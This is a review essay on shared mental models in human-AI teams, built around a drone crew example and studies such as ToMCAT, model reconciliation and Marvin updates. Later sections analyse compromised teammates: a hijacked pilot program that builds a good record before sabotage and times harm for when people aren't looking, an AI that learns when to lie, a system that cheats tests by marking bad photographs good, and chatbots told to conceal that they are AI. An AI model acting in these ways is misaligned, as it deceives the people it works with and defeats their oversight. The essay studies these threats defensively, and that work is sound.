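In 52 missions, ToMCAT identified the right player 65% of the time when tested only on missions it had not learned from. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. On a further 12 missions that human observers also judged, ToMCAT scored 41% and the people scored 33%. Soares and colleagues correctly describe its accuracy as comparable to that of human observers, but the observers did no better than chance. With only 12 missions, the gap between them and ToMCAT is about one mission.

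Unlike the rule-based framework, the experiment had a known answer to check the machine's beliefs against, because the researchers knew which instructions each player had received. They didn't measure what each player believed later in the mission, when the team might have discovered the mix-up by talking, and ToMCAT didn't use the players' speech. ToMCAT also assumed that the team's convention never changed and that blocks had one of the two listed meanings. When one player used block 2 to mark rooms full of rubble, the program counted this as evidence of the swapped instructions. ToMCAT only observed the team, so the experiment can't show whether telling the players about a false belief would have helped.

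### Correcting the person's model of the machine

All this improves the machine's model of the people. The machine can also improve people's model of it by explaining its plans. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) points out that a sensible plan can look foolish to somebody with a different model. Explaining the plan in terms of the machine's own model may not help, because the person doesn't share that model. The paper proposes that the machine find the difference between the two models that makes the plan look wrong, and explain only that.

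Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for delivering a block has four steps: pick up the block, tuck, move, put down the block. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem sees the tuck as a waste of time. The four-step plan is the shortest that works in the robot's model, but in the person's model three steps would be enough.

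An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in that model. Here the only change needed is to add the condition that moving requires a tucked arm. The three-step plan then no longer works in the person's model, so the four-step plan is now the best. To find an explanation, the program starts with the person's model and searches through corrections that each bring it closer to the robot's. It stops at the smallest set that makes the robot's plan the best one.

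The short explanation covers only one of the three differences between the two models of Fetch. The person still doesn't know that moving requires a lowered body, or that tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. If they later learn the first fact but not the second, the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | What the machine tells the person | Drawback |
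|---|---|---|
| Full model difference | Everything on which the models differ | Can be very long |
| Differences within the plan | Only differences about actions in the plan | May miss the reason the person prefers another plan |
| Shortest complete explanation | The fewest changes that make the plan optimal | Later learning can undo it |
| Shortest lasting explanation | The fewest changes that no remaining difference can undo | Longer, and harder to compute |

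For Fetch, the lasting explanation would add that tucking lowers the body. A machine can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that makes sense to the person, even if that plan is slower or uses more resources. The drone crew's pilot program might climb early simply because the photographer expects it to, but this won't work if the expected manoeuvre is impossible.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction (2024)* specifies that the machine has to correct the person's estimate of the machine's model. The photographer may know well how a human pilot would fly and still be mistaken about what the program can do.

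The method assumes that the machine's model is right. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming (2019)* states this assumption, but notes that an explanation may reveal an error in the robot's model. Suppose the pilot program's model wrongly puts the radius at six miles, and the program convinces the photographer. Their models are now more similar but less accurate, as in the ten-question example. Chakraborti and colleagues allow the person to argue back and have the robot's model changed, but their algorithm only computes changes to the person's model. Every correction the algorithm offers is true according to the robot's model, but a machine used for deception could offer corrections that aren't.

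The machine also has to know the person's model before it can find the differences. Chakraborti and colleagues supply that model, in the same formal language as the robot's. They also assume that the person can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. *On Model Reconciliation (2022)* does not require the machine to know the person's model in advance. Its robot and human exchange information in rounds, and the robot learns about the person's model from the replies. It still assumes that communication is perfect and both parties are truthful.

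### Language models as teammates

Language models offer another way around the problem because they can interpret ordinary questions. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics (2026)* describes a system in which a language model uses the user's question and the robot's records of objects and its surroundings to predict where the user's model differs from the robot's. For example, if a user asks why the robot has gone to the kitchen for a cup, the language model might infer that she thinks there is one on the table. Nobody has to write out her beliefs beforehand, and the explanation can cover facts about the room as well as the merits of a plan.

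Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, write that AI agents built on language models also infer what their human partners prefer and intend, and anticipate how they will respond. The modelling is then mutual, because the person adapts to an agent that is adapting to its picture of her, and the agent may serve preferences she never stated. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often such inferences are right. ToMCAT suggests testing this by giving people different information without telling them it differs, then asking the language model who believes what.

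A machine that made good inferences about people would still have to work out when to interrupt them. Luther (2026) draws on a study of AI agents that offered unrequested help in small teams working under time pressure, and reports recurring problems with the content, timing and position of the agents' contributions. CAST's formula penalizes a useless message, but by the same amount whether the photographer is idle or two seconds from the target.

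People's model of the machine is a different problem, because a new teammate will naturally ask a language model what it can do, and it can answer fluently. Lou and colleagues warn that fluent explanations may have little evidence behind them, and that their coherence can hide this. The warning applies to a language model's description of its own abilities, which is generated like any other text it produces. The navigator could ask the pilot program whether it can follow a reference spread over several messages, but she would learn more by sending it 20 split messages and counting how many it gets right. Until somebody has checked the program's description of itself against such a test, it is safer to treat it as an unverified claim.

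Even a tested model of the machine can quickly go out of date. Lou and colleagues note that an agent's behavior can change between sessions because of an update to the underlying model, new instructions from the developer, access to new tools, or a growing memory of past conversations. The name and interface may stay the same, and users may not know that anything has changed.

The crew may have learned that the pilot program reads a missing "s" as "no speed limit". If an update makes the program read it as "same limit as last time", the navigator and the photographer will still agree with each other completely, but both will be wrong about the pilot. Because mental models change slowly, the two may keep sending the old one-line messages while they lose several photographs. The crew may also miss an improvement. If the updated program can follow split messages, they may keep packing everything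 into one line because that used to be necessary.

Model reconciliation would mean telling the crew about each change that affects their plans. This is feasible for Fetch, whose designers wrote down what every action requires, so a program can compare the old list with the new one. A language model has no such list, so its developers would have to run the old and new versions on the crew's usual messages and look for differences. They could miss a change in a situation they didn't think to test.

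### Does the machine have a mental model?

Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that intelligent autonomous systems can't generate shared situation awareness with people, for three reasons. The systems don't have a wide enough range of responses to match the situations they meet, they can't reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and they have no feedback that works like pain or pleasure to signal how things are going.

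The second claim looks too strong if it covers every machine. The program that explains Fetch's plan works out which plan would be best if the person believed something else, which is a narrow form of reasoning about how things might have been. The third is probably true of Fetch, but it isn't obvious why a robot would need anything like pain to track whether a rescuer knows a door is blocked. Something like pain might matter more for whether the robot cares about the result, or can tell when an unfamiliar situation is going badly.

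The issue hardly arises under Jonker and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a person and a machine give matching answers, even if they have nothing else in common.

There is still a useful difference between a machine that models its teammate and one that is merely predictable. A lift is very predictable and its passengers have a good model of it, but the lift doesn't model what they know. It will take someone to the third floor whether or not she knows that the floor is closed. The machine in the blocked-door example acts differently depending on what the rescuer seems to know. Researchers can test for this by changing only what a person has been told and seeing whether the machine acts differently.

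Passing that test wouldn't show that the machine understands people the way they understand each other. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that ToMCAT assumes from the start that players have beliefs, and tries only to infer what those beliefs are. That is enough for the machine to warn the rescuer at the door, provided its model of how she behaves is accurate.

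## Do people and machines coordinate better when their models agree?

People work better with a machine when they understand it accurately, and especially when they know when it fails. It is much less certain that agreement between the models helps in itself, because researchers have seldom measured it. Of nine experiments with teams in which no member was working against the team, only one compared the models of different teammates. Three used questions or tests to measure what people believed about their teammates, and the other five inferred it from choices, messages or scores. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points to one reason for the lack of measurements. In 2022, it was still unclear how to quantify a shared model in a team that includes software.

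### Knowing when to ignore the machine

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game around knowing when a machine is wrong. The player works on an assembly line with a program called Marvin, which labels each object as defective or not. The player can accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button, which always finds the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents.

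The true labels are random, so nobody can get better at spotting defects, but Marvin's mistakes follow a rule. For example, Marvin may be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who accepts every label earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, which is no better than pressing "compute" every time. A player who knows the rule averages 3.2 cents, so everything the team earns comes from the player's model of Marvin.

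Bansal and colleagues hired 25 crowd workers for each version of the game, and on average their play got closer to perfect over the rounds. One worker, for example, lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its labels for small blue ones and lost money on those too. She then learned to override the blue ones, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. The researchers inferred this reasoning from her clicks, without asking her what she was thinking.

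The workers earned more when the rule for Marvin's errors was simple. Their scores were higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, and generally fell as the number of visible features increased. Bansal and colleagues also conclude that consistent errors are easier to learn. Suppose Marvin gets one small circle in ten right. Overriding it on every small circle is still the best policy, but a player who accepts its one correct answer may abandon that policy.

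So for the drone crew, a pilot program's accuracy is only part of what makes it a good teammate. The crew can learn in a morning that a program loses track of every split message. They might lose more photographs with a program that failed half as often, but for reasons that depended on the wording, the target and the length of the conversation. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, also treats people's ability to detect errors as a separate factor in team performance, and notes that little research has compared different patterns of error.

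The game's results probably overstate how reliably people learn. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of crowd workers to remove spam, but people who tried hard and never found the rule would also have scored badly. The game also involves very little teamwork, because Marvin has no model of the player and neither has to act in time for the other.

*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* surveyed people directly about their models of an AI agent after they had played an online game with it. Participants who won more often had better estimates of the agent's abilities. This fits the Marvin results, although it is only a correlation. The paper also argues that understanding the underlying technology isn't enough to form a good model, and that people have to study the agent's behavior, which was the only information Marvin's players had.

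### A better machine and a worse team

Improving a machine's accuracy can lead people who have learned its weaknesses to make mistakes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a 150-round version of the game, raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after 75 rounds. For some players, the updated Marvin failed only on objects it had failed on before, such as small blue squares when it had previously failed on all blue squares. For others, it failed on some objects it used to get right.

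The compatible update raised scores, but the incompatible one left teams doing worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn the new rule by losing money.

A made-up example shows why the damage can be so large. Over 100 objects, a player who knows the old rule accepts Marvin's 80 correct labels and earns $3.20. The new Marvin is right about 85 objects but wrong about 10 of the 80 she has learned to accept. If she carries on as before, she earns 70 × 4 cents and loses 10 × 16 cents, which leaves $1.20. Once she learns the new rule, she can earn $3.40 per 100 objects, 20 cents more than before the update. If it took her 100 objects to notice the change, she would need another 1,000 to win back the $2.00 she lost. Much of that loss comes from the steep penalty. With a penalty of 4 cents instead of 16, the same update would cost her 80 cents over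 the first 100 objects.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example it is 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. They then calculated the score in simulations, without human participants, of updates to programs that predict whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will default. Each old version learned from 200 examples and each new one from 5,000. The extra data improved the predictions in all six comparisons, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, one of the hospital models, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases that the old version had got right.

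Ordinary training pays no attention to what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a term that does:

training penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (ordinary penalty on examples the old version got right)

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more the program is penalized for getting something wrong that it used to get right. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but increasing it further made the predictions noticeably worse.

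The drone crew whose pilot program starts reading a missing "s" differently is in the same position as the player with the incompatible Marvin, except that the player sees the result after every object. Many people who rely on machines wait much longer to see results. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, and who has learned to trust its predictions about elderly patients. An update improves the program's accuracy from 95% to 98% but introduces errors on the elderly. The doctor could act on many wrong predictions before finding out that any of them were wrong.

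### Telling people about their machine teammates

Marvin's players had to work out their model for themselves. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) gave 117 participants the model in the instructions, then tested whether they understood it. The participants acted as disaster planners. On each of 12 maps, a program marked a block of nine squares in a 10 × 10 grid as the best area for a resource, and the participant then chose a square in the grid to place it.

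Two special squares created the misunderstandings. A red square was valuable but too dangerous for people, so participants couldn't use it. Only one of the program's two versions took this into account. A purple square marked an evacuated area and cost 25 points, but Walsh told four of the five groups that it was crowded and worth 50. Some of these misinformed participants also heard that the program valued purple squares differently and sometimes made mistakes, but they weren't told whose value was correct. The rest heard that the program had the same information as they did and was always accurate.

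| Group | Person's model of the task | Person's model of the program | Program's model of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shared model | Right | Right | Right |
| Two-way team model | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Person models program | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Program models person | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| No team model | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Walsh concludes that shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. A two-way team model improved performance, while one-way models had both good and bad effects. People consulted the maps less when the program had a model of them, but having their own model of the program did not significantly change how much they consulted the maps.

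The group with the complete shared model had correct information about purple squares, so any lead it had over the others combines the benefit of sharing a model with the benefit of being right. Comparing the four misinformed groups is fairer because they all held the same false belief about the task. Even there, what Walsh calls the program's model of the person amounts to knowing that she can't use red squares. A program without that model will sometimes recommend an area because of a red square, which is bad advice whatever one thinks about mental models. Avoiding such advice would still count as a success for the theory, because one purpose of a team model is to spare teammates useless suggestions.

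Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), found a case where knowing about the machines seemed to hurt. Each of their 80 participants placed food and a generator in a storm-struck city with the help of two AI agents, one for each resource. Each agent also combined the same two maps, of flooding and of no-go areas, into its own summary map. The two summaries always matched for half of the participants and could conflict for the other half. Within each half, the researchers told 20 people how the agents handled the maps and where the agents went wrong, and gave the other 20 no such information.

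When the summaries conflicted, the people who knew nothing about the agents made better decisions on average. They also opened the maps more often and took longer over each decision. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the contradictions made them more cautious, while the briefed participants began with an "illusion of understanding". The briefed participants reported less mental effort and went along with the agents more often.

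Narayanan and Feigh are more optimistic about the briefing than these results seem to warrant. They stress that briefed participants improved significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.0 point per task, while the others' gain of 0.6 points could have been chance. But each figure has a margin of about 0.4, so they are too close to show that the briefed group was learning faster. The briefed participants' greater willingness to accept suggestions isn't obviously good either, since each agent was wrong half the time and these participants were no better than the others at accepting the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones. Twelve tasks may have been too few for the briefing to help.

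When the summaries matched, the briefing made almost no difference to the quality of decisions. Both matching summaries were wrong in 6 of the 12 tasks, so a participant who suspected an error had no correct summary to use. When the summaries conflicted, one of them was right. Participants whose agents agreed therefore lost their best warning of an error, a disagreement between the summaries, much as A and B lost theirs in the ten-question example.

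### Teams that have to act together

In the experiments so far, a machine gives advice and a person decides. Teams that divide up the work depend much more on timing, and the evidence on shared models in those teams is less direct.

In *Let's Think Together!*, Beau Schelble and colleagues report the only experiment of the nine that measured how similar team members' models were. Teams of three worked in NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in which they had to divide scarce resources under time pressure. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members. Team cognition developed over repeated rounds in much the same way in both kinds of team, and communication sped it up. The teams with AI members benefited especially from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly.

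However, people trusted the AI teammates less and felt that the team had less of a common understanding. The similarity of team members' models was inconsistent in the human-AI teams. Some of these teams may have formed a shared model while others never did, or the inconsistency may reflect the difficulty of measuring similarity. In a team of three with two AI members, researchers can't compare the one person's answers with another person's, so they have to find some way to record the software's model. Either way, the experiment gives no clear sign that human-AI teams reach the kind of agreement that research on human teams associates with good performance.

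The Arizona State University drone experiments looked at conversation instead, distinguishing between pushing information (sending it before anybody asks) and pulling it (asking for it). If the theory is right, a crew with a good team model should push more and pull less.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* summarises the second of these experiments, in which 30 teams each flew five 40-minute missions. Ten teams had a software pilot built with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought. In another ten, the pilot was an untrained participant, like the other two team members. In the last ten, the pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script and asked the others for information at the right moments.

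The researchers scored overall performance and how efficiently each team dealt with its targets. For the efficiency score, a team started with 1,000 points and lost one point for each second inside the radius and 200 for a missed or bad photograph.

| | Software pilot | Untrained human pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Efficiency at targets | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
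| Overcoming unexpected problems | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Communication | More pulling than pushing | More pushing than pulling | More pushing than pulling |
| Regularity of messages (one example team) | 52% | 34% | 47% |

Teams with the software pilot matched the ordinary human teams on overall performance and on unexpected problems, but they were slower or less successful at the targets, where timing matters most. They also sent and requested less information. The researchers describe the software teams as rigid and the untrained human teams as unstable, and they say the experimenter's teams had a useful balance between the two. The regularity figures are determinism scores. The example teams' scores of 52% and 47% are close, so the figures help illustrate this idea but are weaker as evidence for it.

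Teams that pushed more information generally performed better. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* attributes the software teams' weakness to the pilot knowing its own needs but not those of its teammates in time, which amounts to saying that it had a poor team model. That is plausible, but the researchers inferred anticipation from who sent what to whom and did not measure any team model. The software pilot also had very limited language, and an ambiguous message could make it malfunction. Its teammates may have volunteered less information because writing to it was a chore, even if they knew exactly what it needed.

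The experimenter's success also has more than one explanation. As a trained pilot, the experimenter knew what the other two had to supply and when, which suggests that one member with a good team model can improve a whole crew's performance. But the experimenter was also better practised than a student who had just learned the task. Although pushing information goes with good performance, the experimenter's script consisted largely of questions. Well-timed questions seem to do no harm, and they may teach the navigator to send the figures unasked next time.

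### Taking a person for a machine, and a machine for a person

The earlier drone experiment used a human pilot in all 20 of its three-student teams and varied only what the other two members believed about the pilot. In ten teams, the researchers told the navigator and the photographer that the pilot was a synthetic agent. The other ten teams knew that their pilot was human.

Teams that believed their pilot was synthetic processed their targets less efficiently. They planned less with the pilot, made more suggestions to it, and communicated in more regular patterns. In the researchers' two example teams, determinism, a measure of this regularity, was 78% in the team that believed its pilot was a machine and 46% in the team that knew its pilot was human. Yet the misled participants liked their pilot more and reported a lower workload, so they would not have noticed from their own experience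 that the team was coordinating badly.

This comparison comes closer than the second experiment to isolating the effect of a mistaken team model, because the pilots in both groups were ordinary students. Some of the difference might still come from having met, since members of the all-human teams signed their consent forms together and saw one another during the session, while the misled participants never saw their pilot. The result also needs repeating, because each group had only ten teams. In these two experiments every team member wanted the photograph, but in a third experiment in the series an attacker took over the pilot.

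It now looks easy to make the opposite mistake and take a machine for a person. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member groups that discussed a problem by text for ten minutes. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI members with ordinary names such as Kevin and Stuart. The researchers didn't tell participants that any member might be an AI, and they instructed the AI members never to reveal it. Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure.

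Participants correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and human teammates 55.8% of the time. They also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI. They labeled machines "AI" hardly more often than they did people, which suggests that most of the correct answers were guesses. They might well have done better if they had known from the start that the group could include a machine. The programs also made deliberate typing errors and used casual phrasing to pass as human, which a pilot program on a drone crew would not need to do.

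Yan and colleagues didn't measure mental models, so applying their result to shared ones is an inference. A person can apply what she knows about software only to a teammate she recognises as software. If the navigator mistakes the pilot program for a person, she will expect it to follow references between messages, as a person would. If she mistakes a person for a program, she may plan less with him, as the misled students did in the drone experiment. In both cases she could have excellent models of programs and of people and still use the wrong one.

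The AI members also influenced their groups whether or not people could tell they were AI. Yan and colleagues made some of them supportive and others contrarian. The contrarian ones questioned assumptions and raised counterarguments while sticking to the task. A supportive AI in a group with two people improved the quality of the discussion, while a contrarian one lowered it and made people feel less safe speaking up.

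On one of the three tasks, though, the contrarian AI seems to have helped. Participants ranked items by their usefulness for surviving a crash in a frozen wilderness, before and after the discussion, and the researchers compared both rankings with an expert's. People grouped with a contrarian AI and one other person improved by about 0.85 of a standard deviation more than people in all-human groups. No such gain appeared on the creative and ethical tasks, which have no expert answer to move towards.

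## How can a compromised teammate turn shared expectations against the team?

Team members save time by acting on shared expectations without confirming them, and a compromised teammate can exploit this in four ways. People check less when they expect a teammate to be right. One false item in the shared picture misleads everyone who relies on it. A member who knows what the others expect can do harm while appearing normal. Anyone who can see the shared model can also see the team's plans and weak points. Each of these arguments has a counterargument, and most of the evidence on both sides comes from teams and operators who were not under attack.

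### What may have gone wrong

The same lost photograph can have several causes, and the crew would have to look in a different place for each.

| Situation | In the drone crew | What the crew would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked machine | An attacker controls the pilot program | What the program is doing now, whatever its record |
| Deceived person | The navigator passes on false altitudes in good faith | Where her figures came from |
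| Coerced person | Somebody threatens the navigator, and she sends figures she knows are false | Her figures against a source she doesn't control |
| Corrupted channel | The navigator sends 2,000 feet and the pilot program receives 2,600 | The same figure by another route |
| Machine that departs from its task unattacked | The pilot program marks a bad photograph as good | Whether the results it reports are real |

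The deceived navigator still wants the photograph, so her teammates understand her intentions but are mistaken about what information she has. If the channel is corrupted instead, they may be right about both, but the message they receive has been altered. Asking her to repeat the figure over the same channel won't help, because whoever altered the first message can alter the second.

Strictly speaking, the machine in the last row isn't compromised, since no attacker has touched it. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026), a review of conflict between people and AI, notes that modern AI systems can deceive people to attain their goals, including by cheating on tests. A system that cheats on a test earns the score without doing the work the testers meant to measure. If developers trained the pilot program to complete as many targets as possible, it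 might learn to mark bad photographs as good, and a search for an intruder would find nothing.

A machine that surprises its teammates may be right rather than compromised. Most of the review concerns "reasonable disagreements", in which a person and a machine reach different conclusions because they have different information. For example, if a program flying a plane doesn't climb into icy cloud as the crew planned, it may still be doing its task.

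### Members check less

Suppose the photographer loses 1 point of attention by checking the altitude, and the team loses 50 points when a harmful act goes unchecked. If the chance of harm at each target is *p*, skipping the check loses 50*p* points on average. Skipping is therefore better when 50*p* is less than 1, or *p* is below 2%. If the crew puts the chance at 1%, it is right to skip the check. Over 100 targets it will lose about 50 points, whereas checking every time would lose 100.

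This works for a faulty altimeter but not for a hijacked pilot program, which can choose when to do harm. If the program behaves well at 99 targets and does its harm at one worth 500 points, a crew that skipped every check, at one point each, has saved 100 points and lost 500, although the program misbehaved only 1% of the time. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is greater than the points a check uses divided by the points the harm would lose, which for that target is 1/500, or 0.2%. A crew that uses one average for every target will miss that the threshold was so low for this one.

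People seem to check reliable machines too little. Researchers call it complacency when someone monitors a system less often than they should and performance suffers. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on the subject, cites research showing that complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems and that people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. The photographer fits this description, since she is watching the camera and her pilot is reliable.

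Understanding a machine may have a similar effect. *Understanding Is Key* observed signallers working with a real automated system and found that those who understood it better and had more faith in it monitored it less and intervened less. The study compared signallers with one another and was not an experiment, and those who intervened less may have been right to. Calling them complacent would require knowing how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work this out for a flight simulator by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention.

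The main counterargument is that a good model of a teammate also makes odd behaviour stand out. Kaminka and Tambe (2011), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, found evidence both for this and for the problem that shared expectations can hide a failure in a simulated battlefield. Three software helicopter pilots had to fly to a waypoint, where two attackers would land while a scout flew on towards the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it missed the waypoint and carried on with the scout. None of the three noticed, because each assumed that the others were following the plan unless it received a message to the contrary. Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of failures from this simulation and a simulated football league, and the software agents involved never detected their own mistake.

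People watching the simulations usually noticed quickly that something was wrong, even when they didn't know the cause. They could see one attacker on the ground and the other still flying, when both should have been doing the same thing. Kaminka and Tambe built a monitoring program on this principle. It stores the relationships that should hold between teammates, infers each one's plan from its visible behaviour, and reports any mismatch. They proved that if the members themselves do the monitoring, a simple version can catch every teamwork failure without false alarms, even if each member watches only certain key teammates and keeps just one guess, possibly wrong, about what each is doing.

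The proof covers faults, not hijacking. The lost attacker did not try to look as if it were landing, but a hijacked one might. A hijacked member might also fail to report what it saw, which matters when the team relies on its members to do the monitoring. A mismatch shows that two members are following different plans, but not which of them is wrong.

Somebody also has to be looking. A good model of the pilot gives the photographer a reason to look less often, but it also makes each look easier. If she knows what the approach should look like, she might lose only 0.2 points by glancing at it instead of 1, and checking would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of harm was above 0.4%. A crew that used its better model to make checks easier, and not just less frequent, would be safer than one with no model. The studies of complacency suggest that people won't do this unless somebody makes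 it part of the routine.

### One false item reaches everybody

On a shared display, the navigator can correct an altitude limit once and everybody has the new figure, but a false limit spreads just as easily. Armies share information this way on a large scale through common operating pictures, which continuously show the same data to several commands (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025). The National Academies committee warned that attacks on information could make people's situation awareness less accurate, and that corrupted data could introduce hard-to-detect biases into an AI system. In 2022 it listed methods for detecting and overcoming such attacks as a research gap.

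A shared source also makes agreement less informative. If the navigator, the photographer and the pilot program all confirm a limit of 2,600 feet after reading it from the same display, the crew has only one confirmation, though it seems to have three. Like A and B in the ten-question example, the three no longer have a disagreement that could alert them to an error.

The false item can also be about a teammate. *TIP* (2023), which models trust in teams of several people and several robots, draws on reputation systems from online trade, which let a buyer learn a seller's reputation without having dealt with the seller. Similarly, a photographer who joins the crew at midday might trust the pilot program because the navigator does. This saves her the morning it would take to learn how far to trust the program herself, but if the navigator is mistaken about it, she will be too.

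Military confirmation briefings are a partial defense. In these briefings, as Madison and colleagues describe them, subordinates explain the mission and their own part in it back to the commander. This exposes misunderstandings before anyone acts on them, but it won't reveal that an altitude is false if everyone has understood it correctly.

Teams can also share less information. The National Academies committee recommends displays tailored to each role, with an optional view of what teammates see. The committee's aim was to prevent overload, but the design would also limit the spread of false information. If only the photographer sees the lens settings, a corrupted setting misleads only her, but nobody else can notice the error.

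A crew can avoid this problem by getting the same information from separate sources. If the navigator takes the altitude limit from the mission file and the photographer has her own copy from the morning briefing, an attacker has to corrupt both copies to keep the two crew members in agreement. Keeping a second source up to date takes work, so a crew would probably do it only for the few facts that could ruin a mission if they were wrong.

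### A good record protects whoever holds it

A member that knows what its teammates expect can build up trust before doing harm, and a simple model shows how much protection this gives. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) represent a person's trust in a machine by a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1. The model keeps two running totals, one that grows with each success and another with each failure. Predicted trust is the first total divided by the sum of both.

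In the version that Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, use, both totals start at 1. If successes and failures also count equally, the formula is:

trust = (1 + successes) ÷ (2 + successes + failures)

A machine with no record has a trust score of 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. After 8 successes and 2 failures, its score is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. Three more failures lower it to 9 ÷ 15, or 0.60, which is still higher than the score of a machine with no record. Without the earlier record, the same three failures would lower the score to 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20. A longer record reduces the effect of new failures further. After 80 successes and 20 failures, three more failures lower the score only from 0.79 to 0.77.

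Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that looked for threats. The participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials, and the model's predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did, so weighting the two equally overstates the protection a good record gives. If each failure counts double, trust in the machine with the good record falls from 0.64 to 0.45 after its three further failures, which is below the starting level for an unfamiliar machine. Some participants, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators" and "disbelievers", didn't fit this steady pattern.

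The model's only evidence about the machine is whether it succeeded, which measures reliability but not intent. Suppose a loyal pilot program would succeed at eight of the morning's ten targets, and so would a hijacked one that is waiting until the afternoon to sabotage the mission. The morning's record is equally likely in both cases, so it can't help the crew tell them apart, though it does rule out an attacker who would have sabotaged everything from the start. The record predicts what the program will do at the important target only if whoever controls the program will want the same thing then. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's reliability stays constant, which is reasonable for a drone with a mediocre sensor. A hijacking breaks that assumption, and the crew continues to trust the program because of how it performed under its previous controller.

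Matthews and colleagues draw a related distinction between performance-based trust, which rests on reliability and competence, and relation-based trust, which rests on qualities such as sincerity. People judge whether someone is trustworthy by their ability, benevolence and integrity. A record of successes mostly shows ability, but the danger from an adversarial teammate comes from a lack of benevolence and integrity.

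However, people are easily misled about benevolence. In one experiment that the review cites, a chatbot seemed more benevolent when it wrote in a warm, humanlike style than when it wrote in a technical one, and an attacker can easily adopt a warm style. To judge a teammate's intentions, the crew would need to see it in a situation where a loyal member and a hostile one would act differently, and an ordinary morning may not include one.

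Having to meet people's expectations also limits what an attacker can do. To keep its record, the hijacked program has to photograph most of the targets, so the crew gets most of what it came for. An accurate mental model also makes harmful behavior easier to notice. A photographer who expects only that the aircraft will be "about right" won't be surprised by a drift of 500 feet, but if she knows that it always levels off within 50 feet of the limit two miles out, a drift of 200 feet will look wrong. But an attacker who cares about only one target can have the program behave perfectly at all the others. Musaffar and colleagues built an AI that used a model of its teammates' trust to decide when to lie. People did come to distrust it, but only after it had harmed their teams.

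### The shared model gives away the plan

Plans that are easy for team members to predict are also easy for an attacker to predict. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) models both cases with an actor that carries out a plan and an observer that tries to work out the actor's goal. The observer knows what the actor can do and which goals it might have, but sees only part of what happens. After each observation, it rules out the possibilities that don't fit what it has seen so far.

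The actor chooses a plan using a model of what the observer can see. It looks for a plan that reaches the goal and leaves the observer with at most *j* possible goals if the observer is a partner, or at least *k* if the observer is an opponent. For example, a robot that can build either a chair or a table might start with the chair's seat, so that a partner knows at once what it is making. If it starts with the legs, which both need, an opponent can't tell which one it is making. Essentially the same search program finds both kinds of plan, and only the test for an acceptable plan and the rule that guides the search have to change.

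Kulkarni and colleagues demonstrated this with a physical Fetch robot that had to add sugar to a cup while a person watched. The robot made its goal clear by asking the person to pass the sugar, which drew their attention, and then picking up the labelled container. It hid its goal by asking the person to stir, which distracted them, and using an unlabelled container. Both plans depend on knowing what the person will notice. Similarly, a loyal pilot program that knows when the photographer will be looking at the camera can avoid interrupting her. If the program is hijacked, it can use the same knowledge to predict when she won't see the altimeter.

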